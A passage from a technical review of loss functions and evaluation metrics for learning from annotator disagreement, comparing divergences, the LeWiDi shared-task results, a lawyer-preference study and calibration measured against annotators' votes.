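Wasserstein-1 fails because turning a prediction into a single vote means moving all of its probability to that label. Averaged over possible votes, probability on "mild" therefore moves a fixed distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, compared with 0.7 for "moderate" and 1.5 for "severe". The expected loss is the average of these three distances, weighted by the predicted probabilities, so it is lowest when the prediction puts everything on "mild".

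A model trained on single votes with Wasserstein-1 puts all its probability on the median label, while one trained with total variation puts it all on the most common label. If the votes came from (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the first model would predict "moderate" and the second "mild".

Jensen-Shannon divergence does not collapse completely. For two labels with true shares p and 1 − p, the average single-vote loss is lowest at the q for which

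p ln((1 + q)/q) = (1 − p) ln((2 − q)/(1 − q)).

At p = 0.7 the solution is q ≈ 0.82, so a 70/30 split becomes roughly 82/18. An even split stays even. Smaller minorities shrink much more, so a 90/10 split becomes 99.8/0.2.

Reverse KL is unusable here, because the labels without a vote make it infinite.

### Why Bregman divergences recover the average

A soft label based on five votes is often far from the annotator distribution, but the average of many such soft labels is close to it. A loss therefore recovers the distribution if its best single prediction for a group of targets is their average. Bregman divergences have this property. Each is built from a strictly convex function φ:

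d(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q) · (p − q).

A Bregman divergence is the height of φ at p above the tangent to φ at q. Taking φ as the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ gives forward KL, the sum of pᵢ² gives the Brier score, and the sum of Pₖ², where Pₖ is the running total of p up to category k, gives squared cumulative distance.

Let p̂ be the soft label from a few votes and p the distribution the votes came from. In d(p̂, q), the term φ(p̂) does not depend on the prediction, and everything else is linear in p̂. Averaging over possible votes therefore gives

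average of d(p̂, q) = d(p, q) + average of d(p̂, p).

The first part is the prediction's distance from the true distribution, which is the same for one vote as for a hundred. The second is sampling noise, which no prediction can remove. In the comment example, this noise adds an average of 0.106 nats to forward KL, so even a perfect model would not score zero. The difference between two models' average scores is still right because the noise cancels.

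Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, proved the converse, that under mild conditions a loss must be a Bregman divergence if the average is the best single prediction for every possible random target. The average can still be the best prediction under other losses in particular cases, as it is under Jensen-Shannon for an even split.

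Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved in *Information Measures* that KL is the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence, which is a sum over labels of qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ) for some convex function f. Jensen-Shannon and total variation are f-divergences, so neither is Bregman. The order of KL's arguments also matters, because the best prediction under reverse KL is a rescaled geometric mean.

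Neither Wasserstein-1 nor Jensen-Shannon can be derived from a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery give a condition from Savage that, on two labels, a symmetric divergence derived from a proper scoring rule must be a linear function of the squared difference between the two probabilities. Wasserstein-1 fails this condition because it is the absolute difference. Jensen-Shannon fails because it can differ between pairs of probabilities that are equally far apart. It is 0.216 nats between 0% and 50% but 0.131 nats between 25% and 75%.

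*Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (Ovcharov, 2015) extends the link between symmetry and squared differences to more labels. The only symmetric Bregman divergences are generalised quadratic distances, such as the Brier score and squared cumulative distance. Researchers who choose Jensen-Shannon because it is symmetric therefore give up the guarantee that forward KL provides with few votes.

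### A 10% minority and five votes per item

In the comment example, the chance that none of the five annotators objects is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Total variation between two labels is the absolute difference in the objecting share, and the median minimizes the average absolute difference from a set of values. Since most of the comments have no objections, the median is zero. Predicting 0% therefore gives an average total variation of 0.100, lower than the 0.118 from predicting the correct 10%. With two labels one step apart, Wasserstein-1 equals total variation, so it also favors predicting 0%.

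The average Brier score is 0.056 for a prediction of 0% and 0.036 for a prediction of 10%. Forward KL is infinite for a prediction of 0% because some comments receive objections.

The next table shows how the best single prediction changes with the number of votes per item when the true share of objectors is 10%.

| Votes per item | Total variation, Wasserstein-1 | Jensen-Shannon | Forward KL, Brier, squared cumulative distance |
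|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 5.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 7.8% | 10% |
| 25 | 8% | 9.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.8% | 10% |

The total variation column changes unevenly because the median must be a share that the votes can produce. With seven votes, only 48% of comments have no objections, so the median rises to one vote in seven. With n votes, the median's error is always less than 1/n. Jensen-Shannon's error shrinks more smoothly. For a minority share p, its estimate is roughly (1 − 2p)/(4n) too low once n reaches about ten.

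More votes remove this bias only if the comments all have the same annotator distribution. Suppose 60% of the comments are harmless and nobody objects to them, while the other 40% are borderline and 25% of people object to each. If the model cannot distinguish the two kinds, it must make one prediction for both. The average objection rate is again 10%. Even with unlimited votes on every comment, the best single prediction is 0% under total variation and about 5.8% under Jensen-Shannon. Forward KL and the Brier score still give 10%, the chance that a random person objects to a random comment from the group.

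The same bias affects evaluation. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) defines a divergence as k-proper if, on average, the divergence between the prediction and the observed shares from k observations is lowest when the prediction is the true distribution. Every divergence derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for all k, but Wasserstein distance has this property only in the limit as k grows.

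In one of their examples, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and there is a single observation. The average Wasserstein distance from the observation is 1/3 for the true distribution but only 1/4 for a prediction that puts everything on 0.5. In their simulations, predictions concentrated on k points still had a smaller average distance than the true distribution for every k up to 25. They conclude that the metric encourages predictions with too little spread. Because it is hard to know when k is large enough, they recommend ranking models with a divergence that is k-proper for every k.

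Their list of such divergences includes KL, but they print its formula with the two distributions swapped. Their own derivation from the logarithmic score gives forward KL, with the observed shares first.

### Biased Wasserstein gradients and the Cramér distance

Bellemare and colleagues found the same problem in the gradients. Stochastic gradient descent updates a model from small samples, on the assumption that their gradients average out to the gradient for the full distribution. This assumption holds for forward KL but not for Wasserstein distance.

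The proof uses two outcomes. If the true share of one outcome is p and the model predicts q, the Wasserstein distance is |q − p|, and its gradient is +1 when q is too high and −1 when q is too low. Training on a sample replaces p with the observed share, so the gradient depends only on whether q is above or below that share. With one observation per step, the average gradient is 1 − 2p whatever the current prediction. For p = 0.6 this is always −0.2, so training pushes the prediction up to 1. With six observations per step, the prediction settles at 2/3, the median of the observed share.

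A larger sample brings the gradient closer to the correct one for any fixed prediction and target, but it does not remove the worst-case error. Suppose p is 0.99 and the model predicts 0.995. The true gradient is 1. With 100 observations, all of them agree 37% of the time, which makes 0.995 look too low, so the gradient averaged over samples is only 0.27. The minimum may then be in nearly the right place, but training near it remains slow and noisy.

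Bellemare and colleagues suggest that this bias explains why earlier work, including that of Frogner and colleagues, needed to mix Wasserstein and KL losses to get good results, but they do not test this on those systems.

Their remedy is the Cramér distance, which for equally spaced labels is the squared cumulative distance. The derivative of (Q − P̂)² with respect to Q is 2(Q − P̂), where Q is the model's running total and P̂ is the observed one. This is linear in P̂, so averaging it over samples gives the gradient for the true distribution. Other powers of the difference do not have this property. For example, the derivative of |Q − P̂| is the sign of Q − P̂, and averaging that sign over samples does not generally give the sign of the average difference.

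They tested the losses by training a network to predict a song's year of release, from 1922 to 2011, using 90 audio features. Each song has one year, so the network learns from a single vote per song on an ordered scale. The network trained with Wasserstein distance did significantly worse than the others. The Cramér distance gave the lowest root mean squared error and even the lowest Wasserstein distance from the observed years, although KL gave a slightly better likelihood. Losses for image ratings often use the squared difference between cumulative distributions too, as the Cramér distance does.

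Bellemare and colleagues' claim that the Cramér distance is "strictly superior" to Wasserstein for machine learning is too broad for annotator votes. Squaring can favour a model that ignores an extreme minority, as in the earlier five-point example. Their result guarantees that the loss has the right minimum, but does not determine how it ranks imperfect models. They also leave open how noisy the Cramér gradients are.

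### Training on one vote at a time

Under repeated labelling, an item with 100 votes becomes 100 training examples with one vote each. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) analyse a similar method that draws one vote per item at the start of each pass through the data. With cross-entropy, the gradient for a single vote y is qⱼ − 1 for the chosen label and qⱼ for the others. Its average over the votes is qⱼ − pⱼ, which is the gradient for the full soft label.

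The single-vote and soft-label gradients differ only in noise. The average squared length of the single-vote gradient is larger by 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of votes for class i. This difference is zero when everyone agrees and 0.54 for a 62/25/13 split, even when the model already predicts those shares. The noise does not necessarily harm the trained model. In experiments on CIFAR-10H with 5 to 50 votes per image, training on single votes gave a lower soft-label cross-entropy than training on soft labels.

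Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that one sampled vote per item worked as well as the full distribution for fitting a temperature, the single number that adjusts a trained model's confidence. This is a favourable case because all the items are used to estimate one number.

With Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein-1 or total variation, training on individual votes instead of a soft label changes what the model learns. For an item with a 70/30 soft label, the prediction that minimizes Jensen-Shannon is 70/30 if the loss uses the soft label, but about 82/18 if it uses the same votes one at a time. Collecting many votes per item doesn't prevent this change if the training code samples individual votes, so papers that use these losses should report whether they trained on soft labels or individual votes.

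### Choosing among strictly proper losses

If the model can choose any distribution for a group of similar items, forward KL, the Brier score and squared cumulative distance all lead it to predict the group's average vote distribution. If the model's form restricts that choice, the three losses can lead to different predictions. Tao and colleagues note that temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, so it may be unable to match the votes even with a strictly proper loss. Waghmare and Ziegel add that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data, and that they regularise a model differently when data are limited.

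For two labels, Gneiting and Raftery describe how to compare proper scoring rules by the decisions that depend on the prediction. Suppose a system flags a comment when the predicted share of objectors exceeds a threshold t. The penalty is 1 − t for a missed objection and t for a needless flag. Under suitable conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives each a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). This weight is 21 at a threshold of 5% and 4 at 50%, so forward KL puts about five times as much weight on decisions at 5% as on those at 50%. This makes forward KL the better choice when small minorities matter, provided that their votes are sincere.

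### When a biased loss is useful

A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one if it varies less. If the true objection rate is 10%, the average of N independent votes has an expected squared error of 0.09/N. A fixed answer of 0% has a squared error of 0.01, so it is closer on average when there are fewer than nine votes to pool. That could happen for a comment unlike anything else in the training set, but a network that learns from hundreds of similar comments has far more votes to pool. Even for rare items, mixing the soft label with the dataset's average distribution can reduce the variance. This keeps the loss strictly proper but deliberately changes the target.

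The stronger argument for Jensen-Shannon concerns wrong labels. Englesson and Azizpour assume that each item has one correct label, which noise replaces with probability η by one of the other K − 1 labels at random. They call a loss robust if the best model on the noisy labels is also the best on the correct ones. Write L(j) for the loss when the label is j, and y for the correct label. The average loss on the noisy labels is

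(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) L(y) + (η/(K − 1)) Σ L(j).

If the sum of the loss over all labels, Σ L(j), is the same for every prediction, the noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best model does not change as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. Total variation meets this condition because the sum of 1 − qⱼ is always K − 1. With cross-entropy, the sum depends on the prediction and has no upper limit.

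The Jensen-Shannon loss comes close to having a constant sum over the possible labels. With ten labels and equal weights, the sum ranges from 5.26 nats for a uniform prediction to 6.24 for a fully confident one. Englesson and Azizpour's theorem then implies that replacing 40% of the labels raises the best model's average loss on the correct labels by at most 0.08 nats (the maximum loss is 0.69). Adjusting the weights to bring the loss closer to absolute error lowers this bound towards zero but also slows training.

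On CIFAR-10, they redrew 40% of the training labels at random and measured accuracy against the correct labels. Cross-entropy reached 87.7% and Jensen-Shannon 93.0%. Without added noise, both were close to 96%. On WebVision, a collection of web images with roughly 20% wrong labels, cross-entropy reached 70.7% and Jensen-Shannon 74.6%.

Cross-entropy gave lower accuracy because the network eventually memorised individual wrong labels, and its accuracy fell as it did so. The minimum of the loss is still in the right place. If 40% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine other categories, the correct label still has a 60% share and each wrong one about 4%, so a model that learned these shares would always choose the correct label.

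The advantage also depended on the errors being random. When Englesson and Azizpour instead swapped labels between similar categories, such as cat and dog, Jensen-Shannon scored 92.2% against 92.8% for cross-entropy at a 20% error rate, and 88.0% against 87.1% at 40%. Human mistakes on blurry photographs probably resemble these swaps more than random replacement.

These results support Jensen-Shannon for recovering a single correct label from unreliable ones, but not for predicting how people's opinions divide. Total variation, the fully robust limit, shows why. Suppose everyone agrees that a comment is harmless, but 8% of votes are misclicks. With five votes per comment, 66% of comments show no objections, so total variation gives the correct 0%, while forward KL gives 8%. If instead 10% of people sincerely object, 59% of comments show no objections, so total variation still gives 0%, while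 forward KL gives the correct 10%. A developer who can estimate the misclick rate from items with obvious answers can correct the vote shares for it and then train with forward KL.

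## Tests of the evaluation metrics: required properties, shared tasks and expert judgement

Researchers have also judged metrics by standards other than strict propriety. Some list properties that a good metric should have, some test metrics in competitions, and one group asked practising lawyers to choose between predictions and checked which metrics gave better scores to the ones they chose. After critics showed that cross-entropy behaves oddly, the competition organisers replaced it with Manhattan and Wasserstein distance, neither of which is strictly proper.

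### Properties a metric should have

*Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes properties that a metric for soft labels should have and checks common metrics against them. It reports that cross-entropy can behave counterintuitively. For tasks with two labels, it recommends Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation, and Euclidean distance, which for a single item is the square root of the Brier score.

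It is reasonable to require that a perfect prediction get the best possible score whatever the votes are. Cross-entropy fails this requirement because it can never fall below the entropy of the votes. A perfect prediction of an even split between two labels has a cross-entropy of 0.693, which is worse than the 0.511 a model gets for giving only 60% to a label that annotators chose unanimously. According to the organisers' overview by Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Rizzi raised this problem as a member of a team in the 2023 competition.

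Reporting forward KL instead resolves this objection, because forward KL is zero for every perfect prediction and ranks models in the same order on a fixed test set.

The asymmetry of cross-entropy is harder to remove. Leonardelli and colleagues object that the score depends on the specific values as well as on the distance between the two distributions. Suppose 30% of annotators find a comment offensive, and one model predicts 10% while another predicts 50%. Both are off by 20 percentage points, which is a Manhattan distance of 0.4. The forward KL is 0.154 for the first and 0.082 for the second, so the model that underestimates the minority gets nearly twice the penalty. This asymmetry is unwelcome in a general summary of how far off a model is, but useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid missing the minority.

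With two labels, Manhattan distance is 2|p − q| and Euclidean distance is √2|p − q|, where p and q are the observed and predicted shares of one label. They differ only by a constant factor, so they always rank models identically. The Brier score, 2(p − q)², is also symmetric and ranks predictions for any single item in the same order. Averaged over several items, it can rank models differently because squaring gives large misses more weight. The complaints about cross-entropy are therefore an equally good reason to adopt the Brier score, which is also strictly proper.

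Rizzi and colleagues were more cautious about tasks with more than two labels, doubting that any of the metrics they analysed allows fair comparisons. The number of labels alone can change a score. If annotators are unanimous and a model spreads its probability evenly, the Manhattan distance is 1.0 with two labels, 1.33 with three and 1.8 with ten, although the model is equally uninformative each time. Predictions with the same Manhattan distance can also have different Euclidean distances. For example, errors of (0.2, −0.2, 0) and (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) both give a Manhattan distance of 0.4, but their Euclidean distances are 0.28 and 0.24.

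Kurniawan and colleagues argue for soft accuracy in a similar way. It is symmetric, lies between 0 and 1, reaches 1 only for an exact match, and becomes ordinary accuracy when the votes are unanimous and the model is certain. They took the idea from remote sensing, where a patch of a satellite image may be part water and part land. Some researchers in that field multiply the two shares for each category instead of taking the smaller one. Kurniawan and colleagues rejected this because an exact match can then score less than 1, such as 0.5 when the votes are split evenly between two labels.

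In a satellite image, though, "62% water" describes the patch itself, but a soft label from five annotators is only a rough estimate of the annotator distribution. Properties like these show how a metric behaves when the target distribution is known, not when it is estimated from a handful of votes.

### Cross-entropy in the 2021 and 2023 competitions

In the Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks, the organisers release training data with every annotator's vote, and teams submit predictions for test items whose votes they have not seen. *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition, which had five datasets. The average number of votes per item ranged from 2.5 for photographs of outdoor scenes to 51 for CIFAR-10H. The organisers scored predictions by cross-entropy against a soft label and by F1, a measure of accuracy that combines precision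 and recall, against a single correct label.

Some of the soft labels were processed versions of the votes rather than plain vote shares. For part-of-speech tags and outdoor photographs, the organisers favoured passing the votes through a softmax, which gives some probability even to labels nobody chose. For a dataset about whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned, they favoured the output of MACE, a model that weighs annotators by estimated reliability, and justified this choice by its accuracy against the correct labels. A low cross-entropy on such data means that a model matched the processed votes, not that it predicted how people divide.

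More than 100 groups signed up for the first edition, but only one submitted predictions for the final evaluation, so there is no ranking of teams to study.

The 2023 edition had 30 teams and made cross-entropy the main metric. Leonardelli and colleagues chose four datasets on offensive or abusive language, each with two labels. Each item had three votes in the Arabic tweets judged for sexism, five in the English tweets judged for offensiveness, six in the tweets about Brexit judged for hate speech, and at least three in the conversations with chatbots.

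The results show how much the entropy of the votes affects cross-entropy. The best cross-entropy was 0.185 on the chatbot conversations, where annotators agreed fully on 86% of items, and 0.472 on the English offensiveness tweets, where they agreed fully on 42%. The votes split three to two on nearly 30% of the tweets and four to one on nearly another 30%, so even a model that reproduced every tweet's votes exactly would score about 0.35. A reader who didn't know this might think the leading teams did far worse on the tweets than they actually did.

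The baseline's cross-entropy scores are also partly arbitrary. The organisers' baseline gave the dataset's most common label probability 1 for every item, so its true cross-entropy is infinite if even one annotator chose a different label. But the published scores range from 2.7 to 8.9, so the scoring must have replaced the zero probabilities with some small number, whose size affects the scores.

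The organisers also published F1 scores for 2023, and the results show how much rankings depend on the metric. The same seven teams lead by both measures but in a different order, with king001 third by cross-entropy and seventh by F1. The differences are larger further down the rankings. On the Arabic tweets, two teams tied for the highest F1, 84.8, but came fourteenth by cross-entropy with 0.666, compared with 0.693 for a model that always answers 50/50. On the English offensiveness tweets, the teams eevvgg and UMUTeam had almost the same F1 (81.3 and 80.9), but cross-entropies of 0.500 and 0.729. UMUTeam, which had not used disagreement in training, often picked the right label but predicted the votes less well than a constant 50/50 would.

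Leonardelli and colleagues found that the two metrics correlated moderately on items with medium or high agreement and only weakly on items with low agreement. The 14 best systems predicted the wrong label on 46% of items where the vote was close to even, which is unsurprising because one more annotator could change the majority label on such an item. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that the rankings differ because cross-entropy represents disagreement better. This is plausible, but a difference between two rankings cannot show which of them is right.

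No soft-label metric can distinguish disagreement between groups of annotators from confusion shared by all of them. Six people annotated the Brexit tweets, three of them Muslim immigrants in Britain and three in a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants had all labelled the tweet as hate speech and the control group had not. The soft label for such a tweet is 50/50, the same as if the text had confused everyone equally.

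### Manhattan and Wasserstein distance in 2025

For the third edition, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy, citing Rizzi and colleagues. They instead used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings. They also added a second task, in which systems predict how each named annotator voted. This can distinguish disagreement between two opposed groups from confusion among individual annotators.

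One baseline made random predictions, and the other gave every item the most common soft label in the training data. The table shows the results of the soft-label task, where lower scores are better.

| Task | Labels | Items | Votes per item | Metric | Best team | Most frequent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
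| Irony, nine languages | yes or no | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Paraphrase | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Inference (VariErr) | three, several allowed | 500 | 4 annotators | Manhattan, averaged over labels | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

Fifteen teams took part. Opt-ICL, a language model that receives examples of each annotator's earlier votes, had the best average rank and the lowest (best) scores on sarcasm and irony. A smaller model from the team twinhter had the lowest scores on the other two datasets. Several of these leads were not statistically significant. On paraphrases, for instance, the organisers counted scores of 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200 as a tie.

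An irony score of 0.422 means the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average. Much of that could be sampling noise. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, even a model that predicts exactly 30% has an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 from the votes of five randomly chosen people.

The sarcasm score is harder to interpret. In one example item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi", which four annotators rated 1, 1, 2 and 3. A prediction that puts all the probability on 1 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.75, close to the winner's average, and so does one that puts it all on 2. A system could therefore reach the winning average by predicting the general level of sarcasm without capturing how annotators disagree.

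Leonardelli and colleagues consider the new metrics intuitive and robust, and note that a perfect prediction now always scores zero. They acknowledge that the largest possible score still varies between datasets. This makes raw scores hard to compare, and cross-entropy had a similar problem. The maximum is 5 for sarcasm and 10 for paraphrases, so sarcasm seems the easier task from the raw scores (0.746 and 0.983) but the harder one when each score is divided by its maximum (0.15 and 0.10).

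The change of metric may also have improved the ranking of predictions that ignore disagreement. In 2023, the majority baseline came last or nearly last on every dataset. In 2025, the most-frequent baseline finished ahead of three teams on sarcasm and two on irony. The datasets, teams and baselines also changed between editions, so the metric may not be the cause, but the result is what one would expect from distances that penalise confident errors only mildly.

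Teams also adapt their training to the metric. PromotionGo, which tied for first place on irony, trained its models on absolute error because it matches Manhattan distance. The team also used extra training examples and averaged several models, so its success can't be credited to the loss alone.

### Would another metric have changed the 2025 ranking?

The organisers applied one soft-label metric to each dataset, so the published results do not show directly whether another metric would have ranked the systems differently. There is reason to suspect it would. The three leading systems predicted individual annotators' labels and derived the distribution from those predictions. If a system does this by counting predicted votes, any label with no predicted votes gets a probability of exactly zero, and forward KL is infinite if even one annotator chose that label. The same mistake adds little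 to the Wasserstein distance if the predicted vote was one step away from the annotator's actual label.

The two tasks of the competition also ranked teams differently. On irony, DeMeVa and BoN Appetite tied in predicting the distribution of votes, with Manhattan distances of 0.469 and 0.466. In predicting how each person voted, DeMeVa was wrong on 30% of votes and BoN Appetite on 41%.

Kurniawan and colleagues give more direct evidence by scoring the same predictions in several ways. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with about 100 million parameters, and the much larger LLaMA 3 on majority labels from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. RoBERTa did better by soft accuracy (0.668 to 0.643) and by one minus Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.854 to 0.827). LLaMA did better by entropy correlation (0.100 to 0.044) and perhaps slightly better by accuracy (0.514 to 0.496), although that gap is about the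 size of the variation between training runs. Each item has 100 votes, so a shortage of annotators does not explain why the metrics rank the models differently. RoBERTa's distributions were closer to the votes on average, while LLaMA's entropy tracked human disagreement slightly better, although the correlation was weak for both models.

They also drew votes and predictions at random 500 times and correlated the metrics across the draws. Soft accuracy and one minus Jensen-Shannon divergence had correlations between 0.92 and 0.98. Entropy correlation was almost uncorrelated with every other metric, and they call it an outlier. This simulation is a weak guide to real models because the random predictions were unrelated to the votes, and in that case entropy correlation only fluctuates around zero.

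### Why soft accuracy never exceeds one minus Jensen-Shannon divergence

The two metrics are highly correlated, but their scores give very different impressions of how good a prediction is. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy is never higher than the other metric when the divergence uses base-2 logarithms. They rely on a 1991 theorem by Lin, but there is also a short direct proof.

Take one label with vote share p and predicted share q. Let m = ½(p + q) and t = p/(p + q). The label's contribution to the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

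½ p log₂(p/m) + ½ q log₂(q/m) = m(1 − h(t)),

where h(t) = −t log₂ t − (1 − t) log₂(1 − t) is the entropy of a two-way split. The curve h rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = ½ and falls back to 0 at t = 1. Because it bends downwards throughout, it never drops below the straight lines joining those three points, so h(t) ≥ 2 min(t, 1 − t). The contribution is therefore at most

m − 2m min(t, 1 − t) = m − min(p, q).

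Over all labels, m sums to one and min(p, q) sums to the soft accuracy, so the divergence is at most one minus soft accuracy, which is the result rearranged. The divergence equals this bound only if, for every label, the predicted share matches the share of votes or one of the two is zero.

In the earlier example of an even split and a prediction of 0.2/0.8, the two labels contribute 0.048 and 0.025 to the divergence, so one minus the divergence is 0.93, while soft accuracy is 0.70. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend soft accuracy when readers need to interpret the number, but the bound is no reason to trust how soft accuracy ranks models.

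### What 18 lawyers preferred

Kurniawan and colleagues then asked whether the metrics agree with experts. They worked with Justice Connect, an Australian organisation that gives free legal help, and used about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems written by people seeking help. For each description, an average of 5.5 practising lawyers had selected the relevant areas of law from a list of 33 that included neighbourhood disputes and housing. Agreement among the lawyers was modest, which the researchers attribute to differences in specialisation and experience.

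The researchers trained RoBERTa and LLaMA on these data with 13 methods each. They showed 18 lawyers a text and asked them to select the relevant areas. The lawyers then saw the predictions of two methods and chose the more accurate one, both or neither. This produced 1,248 choices on 445 texts, about eight for each pair of methods. A ranking algorithm turned the choices into a score for each method, with high scores for methods that often beat other frequent winners. The researchers then correlated these scores with each metric's values across the methods.

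Since several areas can apply to one text, the predicted shares need not sum to one. The researchers therefore used soft micro F1, a more general form of soft accuracy. It is twice the overlap between votes and predictions, divided by the sum of both. Soft macro F1 is the average of the same score computed separately for each area. The hard versions use votes and predictions that have first been converted to yes or no.

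| Metric | Correlation, RoBERTa | p-value | Correlation, LLaMA | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard micro F1 | 0.787 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.984 |
| Hard macro F1 | 0.774 | 0.005 | 0.087 | 0.776 |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.804 | 0.001 | 0.343 | 0.249 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.753 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.488 |
| One minus Jensen-Shannon | 0.674 | 0.005 | 0.539 | 0.070 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.339 | 0.281 | 0.125 | 0.689 |

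Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that soft micro F1 and one minus Jensen-Shannon divergence are among the best metrics, because soft micro F1 had the highest correlation with the lawyers' scores for RoBERTa and one minus Jensen-Shannon divergence had the highest for LLaMA. But the correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 13 methods. A correlation of 0.804 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, and 0.674 has one of roughly 0.20 to 0.89. The data therefore don't show whether either metric is better than the other, or better than hard micro F1, which reduces the vote shares to a yes or no. For LLaMA, no metric's correlation was statistically significant.

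The lawyers' ranking may be unstable. Training on soft macro F1 ranked first of the 13 methods for RoBERTa and last for LLaMA. A method's effectiveness may really vary that much between models, but with only eight choices per pair, chance could also have strongly affected the ranking. If the ranking is mostly noise, no metric can correlate strongly with it.

The lawyers also couldn't see the errors that matter most for small minorities, because they saw only areas of law with a predicted probability above 10%. Predictions of 9% and 0.1% therefore looked the same to them. Forward KL differs most from the other metrics in such cases, but the researchers had left it out because they expected it to correlate strongly with the metrics they kept. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer soft accuracy or Jensen-Shannon divergence to forward KL.

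A further difficulty is that each lawyer gave their own answer before judging accuracy. Suppose 70% of lawyers think a problem concerns housing, and each lawyer prefers the prediction closer to their own view. Then 70% of them will prefer a prediction of 100% for housing to the correct prediction of 70%. Experts asked individually can therefore favour an overconfident prediction even if each judges sensibly. Showing experts their colleagues' votes and asking which prediction describes those votes better would test the metrics more directly.

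The study shows that metrics differ in how well they match one group of experts' judgements on a real task, and that the same metric can match them well for one model and poorly for another. Kurniawan and colleagues advise caution because they used a single private dataset that allowed several labels per text.

### Scoring against three to six votes

None of these tests checks whether a metric still favours the right model when each test item has only a few votes, as in most LeWiDi datasets. Soft accuracy is the easiest metric to explain, but both it and Manhattan distance can favour the wrong model in this situation because they share the few-vote bias of total variation. If 10% of people object to each comment, a model that correctly predicts 10% has an average soft accuracy of 0.854 with three votes per comment and 0.894 with six, while a model that always predicts 0% averages 0.900 in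 both cases.

One minus Jensen-Shannon divergence does better here. With three votes, the two models nearly tie at 0.940, and with six votes, the correct model leads 0.962 to 0.945. The correct model has the better Brier score in both cases.

A larger test set doesn't remove the bias, because the bias comes from the number of votes per item. More items only make the wrong result more statistically significant. The organisers' test for ties doesn't protect against the bias either, since it treats the observed votes as the truth.

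No one has shown that this bias changed any team's rank in the 2025 competition. But Leonardelli and colleagues have released the test votes, so teams that kept their predictions could rescore them with the Brier score for irony and squared cumulative distance for the two rating scales.

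## Calibration measured against annotators instead of the majority

The metrics above score each item separately, but calibration is usually measured over groups of items. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts items into bins by the model's confidence in its top label, then averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of items. Accuracy here normally means agreement with the majority label.

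The earlier 62/25/13 example showed that a model can match the votes exactly and still look underconfident on this test. A model that ignores the disagreement can also score better than one that matches it. If annotators split 60/40 on each of 100 items, a model that gives the majority label 60% every time has an ECE of 0.40, while one that gives it 100% has an ECE of zero. Checking each top label against a randomly chosen annotator's vote instead swaps the two scores.

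Majority ECE measures how well a model's confidence in a label matches the probability that most annotators chose it. For these items that probability is 100%, so a confidence of 60% is too low. But one output cannot represent both that probability and the share of people who would choose the label.

### Comparing each item with its votes

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) start from the requirement that a classifier that predicts the annotator distribution for every item should count as perfectly calibrated. They measured the ECE of an "oracle" that outputs the observed vote shares for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI, and of RoBERTa trained on ordinary SNLI labels. The oracle scored 0.25 and RoBERTa 0.14, so the perfect predictor looked worse calibrated.

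"Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree" proposes three measures that compare a prediction with the votes on the same item. The first is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes, which is positive when the model is more uncertain than the annotators. This measure ignores which label gets which share, so predicting 13/25/62 for a 62/25/13 split gives an error of zero. The second is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the votes do. The third and strictest is the total variation distance between the prediction and the distribution of votes.

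| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Majority ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Same ranking of labels | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average absolute entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average total variation | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, here 2.0. It nearly eliminated majority ECE but barely brought the predictions closer to the annotators' votes. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, so the resulting ECE of 0.03 is a best case. Scaling removed many of the largest errors but also left fewer items with almost no error. The average entropy error rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain.

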